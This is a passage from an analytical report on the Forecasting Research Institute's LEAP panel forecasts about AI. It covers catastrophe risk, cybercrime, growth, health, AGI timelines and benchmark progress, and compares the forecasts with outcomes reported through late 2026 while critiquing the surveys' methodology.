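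In September 2026, FRI put a similar question to four leading AI models. Their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, higher than the experts' at every date. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Their success on ForecastBench provides limited support for these numbers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that researchers still need to learn how well AI's forecasting skill carries over to less conventional questions, including conditional ones.

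### Do the conditional forecasts measure AI's effect?

The cybercrime forecasts from Wave 9 show why the gap between two scenarios isn't necessarily the effect of AI. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert's forecasts were:

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
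| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Panelists forecast fraud losses in 2031 that are 52% higher with rapid progress. Their forecast for 2026 is higher too, by 24%, even though the year was almost half over when the survey closed and the scenarios describe the world at the end of 2030. Panelists probably reasoned that if progress turns out to be rapid, AI must already be improving quickly and criminals must already be benefiting.

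Other differences between the two worlds can have the same effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an arms race between great powers, and that the risk of catastrophe is 8% with a race and 2% without one. Suppose also that the speed of AI progress has no effect on the risk, but that progress is rapid in 40% of the worlds with a race and 10% of those without, and slow in the rest. Then 80% of the rapid worlds have an arms race, compared with 40% of the slow ones:

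Rapid: (0.80 × 8%) + (0.20 × 2%) = 6.8%

Slow: (0.40 × 8%) + (0.60 × 2%) = 4.4%

A perfect forecaster would report a higher risk with rapid progress, even though slowing AI down would not reduce it. The numbers are invented, and much of the gap in the real forecasts probably does reflect panelists' beliefs about what AI would cause. FRI wrote that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the added risk. FRI can never check both halves of a comparison, because at most one of the two scenarios will happen.

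The median expert expected reported cybercrime losses to grow more slowly than the roughly 27% a year seen between 2022 and 2025. The rapid forecast implies growth of about 22% a year to 2031, and the slow forecast about 14%. Experts with higher forecasts argued that AI helps attackers more than defenders, who still have to protect old computer systems and people who are easy to fool.

### Governments in Wave 9

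The Economist Intelligence Unit currently classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected that number to stay about the same through 2040. If AI progresses rapidly, however, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least four would be authoritarian and a 5% chance that at least five would be. Panelists who gave high forecasts thought AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't give the matching figure for slow progress, so readers can't tell from the 25% how much of the risk experts attributed to AI.

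FRI also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance by 2030, and the median expert gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those expecting an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model showed that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others thought that governments won't need to act if companies hold models back voluntarily, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

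On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Under the question's exact wording, the order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

### Wave 10: benefits

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about health, wealth and happiness in the next wave. The table gives the median expert forecasts, with a dash where FRI's summary has no figure.

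| Outcome | Recent level | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years (2023) | 85 years | 95 years |
| Annual growth in advanced economies, 2050 | About 2% | – | 5% |
| Annual growth in emerging and developing economies, 2050 | 4.4% (2025) | – | About 6% |

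Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths from the three diseases if progress is rapid, but saw a smaller difference between the scenarios. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would help much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep death rates high even where treatments exist. Several thought AI could help by reducing poverty.

The life-expectancy forecasts look less extraordinary when compared with past gains. Americans gained about 13 years of life expectancy in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023. Over the next 77 years, the median expert expected a gain of 16 years with rapid progress and only six with slow progress. Many panelists expected richer Americans to get most of the extra years.

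Rapid progress would more than double growth in advanced economies, but add much less to growth in developing ones. Some panelists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty, in which workers move from farms to more productive jobs. Poorer countries would still grow slightly faster than rich ones, but catch up more slowly than they do now.

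LEAP's experts were more optimistic about growth than the economists in FRI's separate study, who forecast 3.5% growth for the US in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. LEAP's experts also thought very high growth was more likely. Their median forecast gave a 10% chance of growth of at least 10% in advanced economies, while the top of the economists' 80% range was 7%. The two studies cover different sets of countries, so the comparison is approximate, but a gap this wide probably reflects a real difference of opinion.

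FRI also asked panelists to predict how much money the average US chatbot user would need to be paid to give up AI for a month. Experts and superforecasters both predicted about $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. A few users who value AI very highly can raise this average well above what most users would accept. If nine users would accept $50 and a tenth would demand $4,050, the average is $450. Panelists with high forecasts expected more of these heavy users, while those with low forecasts expected casual new users to pull the average down.

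For comparison, FRI cited 2019 experiments that valued search engines at $17,530 a year and email at $8,414. The 2026 forecast for AI comes to $5,400 a year. FRI warns that its method differs from the one used in those experiments, so the figures don't show that people value email more than AI.

Almost nobody expected AI to make people much more satisfied with their lives. In the Gallup World Poll, people rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the world average was 5.44 in 2025. Most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6, whether AI progress was slow or rapid, and none was above 6.1. Panelists noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly moved the average. Some also thought the wealth from AI wouldn't reach most people, or that losing work to AI would leave many without a sense of purpose.

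## How have the forecasts moved, and how do they compare with events?

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's long-term impact. AI systems have since passed several of their forecasts in mathematics and programming, some more than four years early.

### The same question, nine months apart

FRI repeated a question for the first time in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked again where AI's impact on society will stand at the end of 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. Panelists divided 100% among the top six levels:

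| Level | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | The video recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event | The rise of humans |

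To turn a panelist's answer into a single expected level, FRI can multiply each level by its probability and add the results. In Wave 8, experts on average gave 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. That leaves 30% for the lower levels. If 20% of it went to Level 7 and 10% to Level 6 (an invented split), the expected level would be:

(6 × 0.10) + (7 × 0.20) + (8 × 0.35) + (9 × 0.24) + (10 × 0.11) = 8.06

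An expected level of 8 can describe someone who is sure of Level 8 or someone who thinks Levels 6 and 10 are equally likely. The expected level also understates how much the extreme outcomes matter, because the scale is roughly logarithmic. If each level meant ten times the impact of the one below, Level 10 would account for about 80% of the impact experts expect, even though they give it only an 11% probability.

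The Forecasting Research Institute compared the expected levels of people who had answered both times:

| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts, while the public fell slightly further behind. The share of returning experts who thought Level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from Level 7, at 38%, to Level 8, at 43%.

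The average expert's probability of Level 8 or higher rose from 63% in Wave 1 to 70% in Wave 8, and that of Level 9 or higher rose from 32% to 35%. FRI describes the change as a move towards a "technology of the millennium", but the probability of exactly Level 8 rose by four points and that of Levels 9 and 10 together by three. These averages include people who answered only once, so changes in who took part may explain some of the difference.

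The comparison of returning panelists avoids that problem but has others. Only 264 experts and superforecasters completed both waves, about two-thirds of the number on the panel at launch, and those who left might have changed their minds differently. Among the participants who stayed, 74% ended within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one level. One level is a wide margin, more than twice the average change in any group. The large moves in both directions also suggest that some people answered a vague question differently on a different day.

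A good forecaster shouldn't expect to revise a forecast upwards, because any progress they can foresee should already be in it. If the rise is real, returning panelists probably saw more progress in those nine months than they had expected. But two surveys can't establish a trend. Nobody can check whether the new answers are more accurate, either, because FRI will never resolve this question. In its posts on Wave 9 and Wave 10, FRI doesn't describe any question as a repeat.

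### When does the panel expect AGI?

The median expert in Wave 8 gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

These forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is the 80% chance that it happens at all multiplied by the 50% chance that, if it happens, it does so by 2050. By the same rough arithmetic, the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The forecasts are also for the year in which a majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists, which could be some time after a company builds it.

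The Forecasting Research Institute gives two definitions of AGI in the same post. In the main text, AGI is a commercial system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, meaning someone better than 90% of their peers, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

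In a footnote, FRI instead refers to the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote requires higher performance but sets no limit on cost and doesn't require success in every occupation. FRI doesn't explain the difference. A system that outperformed top humans in most office jobs but did poorly in a few could meet the footnote's definition but not the one in the text.

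Many experts seem to think AI could transform society before the panel agrees that AGI has arrived. Their median forecasts imply roughly a 20% chance of agreement by 2039, but on average they gave a 35% chance that AI's impact will reach at least Level 9 by the end of 2040. The comparison is approximate because a few very high answers can raise an average more than a median.

### How long a task can AI complete?

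METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. A model with an "80% time horizon" of two hours succeeds about 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when Wave 8 opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was more than the public's median forecast and about 18 minutes short of the experts'.

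FRI also asked when a model would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Together, the experts' two forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. They expected growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4, about 1.2 doublings, within just over eight months, but allowed three to four years for growth from 3.4 hours to eight, which is about the same number of doublings. Some experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but others may not have noticed that their answers implied one.

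### Will AI make people better off?

The Forecasting Research Institute found that 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall impact on the US over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

About 73% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 49% of the public. Experts were also more likely to expect people to get better at making difficult decisions (58%, compared with 37% of the public). Slightly more of the public (39%) expected people to get worse at making them.

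Roughly two-thirds of both experts and the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, as did about half of superforecasters.

### Which forecasts have events overtaken?

A forecast can prove too low long before FRI resolves the question. For example, panelists might forecast the best score any model will reach by 2030, and a model might beat that score in 2026. FRI would still have to apply its rules in 2030. In its posts on Waves 4, 8, 9 and 10, FRI doesn't announce the formal resolution of any question.

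Many of the comparisons below come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and scored his own forecasts alongside other panelists'. The table gives the median expert forecast, except for revenue, where it gives the superforecasters' forecast that Todd quotes.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far | Status on 5 December 2026 |
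|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% | 40% | Date passed; forecast too low |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 | Overtaken |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 | Overtaken |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Overtaken |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2030 | 33% | At least 33% | Reached |
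| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Open |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | Date passed; forecast too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | About $105 billion by August 2026 | Overtaken |
| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2030 | 20% chance | AI appears to have solved one in September 2026; formal validation pending | Open; awaiting the Clay Institute |

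Todd's title is broader than this evidence. Benchmark forecasts are among the first that anyone can check, while many of LEAP's forecasts about drugs, electricity and driverless cars concern 2027 or later. The mathematics and programming results also reflect some of the same improvements in AI reasoning, so they aren't independent tests of the panel's judgement.

#### Mathematics

The forecasts missed most clearly on FrontierMath. According to Todd, the best score at the end of 2025 was 40%. Murphy and colleagues report that three-quarters of experts had given a median forecast of 37.5% or less, so most were too low even over a few months. But the typical expert hadn't ruled out a score of 40%, since their 75th percentile was 41.3%.

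The longer-range forecasts did much worse. The typical expert's 75th percentile for the end of 2030 was 93%, and AI scored 94%, more than four years before that date. Only 23% of experts had expected a score of at least 90% by then. FRI's question is about the highest score achieved, so a later, lower score can't change the answer. FRI could still adjust or disqualify a score if it found that a model had trained on the problems.

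According to Todd, AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, although mathematicians haven't formally validated the result yet. The problem, Navier–Stokes, concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. The median expert had given a 20% chance of such a result by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. A straight line between those two points reaches 50% in mid-2038. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd also cites, gave a much later median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind.

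The question stays open until the Clay Institute reports a solution. If it hasn't reported one by the end of 2027, FRI's rules would settle the forecast for that date as "No", even if the AI solution from 2026 later turns out to be correct. Todd thinks formal validation could take several years.

The delay could let a poor forecast receive an excellent score. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027 and now calls that estimate "woefully off". Under FRI's scoring rule, the penalty would be 0.86 if the answer is yes and 0.005 if it is no. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as FrontierMath requires, and having new mathematical ideas.

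#### Programming

LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) tests AI on difficult programming problems. In Wave 4, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* confirms that the question will resolve at 33% or higher, even if models do worse on later sets of problems.

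A reader commented under FRI's post that the set contained only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the four leading models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which the reader thought was a smaller advance than the percentages suggest. That caution about the size of the jump is reasonable, but the forecast was still too low. Panelists were predicting the best model's score, and 14% is about two problems out of 15.

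Todd gives an even higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, which would be eight of 15 problems. Not everyone on the panel expected slow progress, and a quarter of superforecasters had forecast at least 60% by 2030.

#### Use at work

According to Todd, generative AI assisted 5.7% of US work hours at the end of 2025, compared with the median expert forecast of 4%. Experts again seem to have expected too little, though the low baseline they saw probably explains much of the gap.

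A forecast of 4% meant a doubling from the outdated 2% baseline. If Todd's figure belongs to the same series as the revised baseline of 4.1% for November 2024, use grew by only about 39% over the next 13 months. If the experts had seen the revised baseline and still expected use to double, they would have forecast about 8%, which would have been too high. The miss is therefore weak evidence that the experts underestimated how quickly people would adopt AI.

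#### Revenue

Todd writes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but doesn't say which survey the forecast came from. It may not be a LEAP forecast.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the two companies' combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. You and Bye work at Epoch AI, which also runs FrontierMath.

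When a customer buys access through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives. Using OpenAI's method for both companies would lower their combined total, but Anthropic's $65 billion would have to fall by almost a quarter for the total to drop below $90 billion.

Todd's own forecast for the end of the year was much higher, at $225 billion, and he thinks it may prove too optimistic. It is still possible, though, since You and Bye estimate that combined revenue took about four months to double before August, and another doubling at that pace would bring it to $210 billion around the end of November. They warn against taking such calculations literally because the reported figures and dates are uncertain.

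#### Why were the benchmark forecasts too low?

Todd says his own forecasts were wrong because AI progress sped up in 2024 and, in early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster pace would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one.

He also misread what small improvements meant. Low scores tend to grow by a multiple rather than by a fixed number of points, so a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not to 12%. A forecaster who expects the same number of extra points each year will soon forecast too low.

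Other panelists may have made the same mistakes, though Todd's account is evidence about only one person. In its Wave 4 post, the Forecasting Research Institute says one of its earlier studies also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older AI benchmarks.

Todd concludes that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he says, what they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The panel's scepticism about company leaders therefore looks less justified for AI's abilities, but not necessarily for its effects on the economy.

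#### What held up?

Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd judged in October 2026 that they had been right. For LEAP this success is only provisional, because its Wave 1 forecasts of job numbers don't resolve until 1 January 2028. The median expert expected white-collar employment to keep growing, though more slowly than before.
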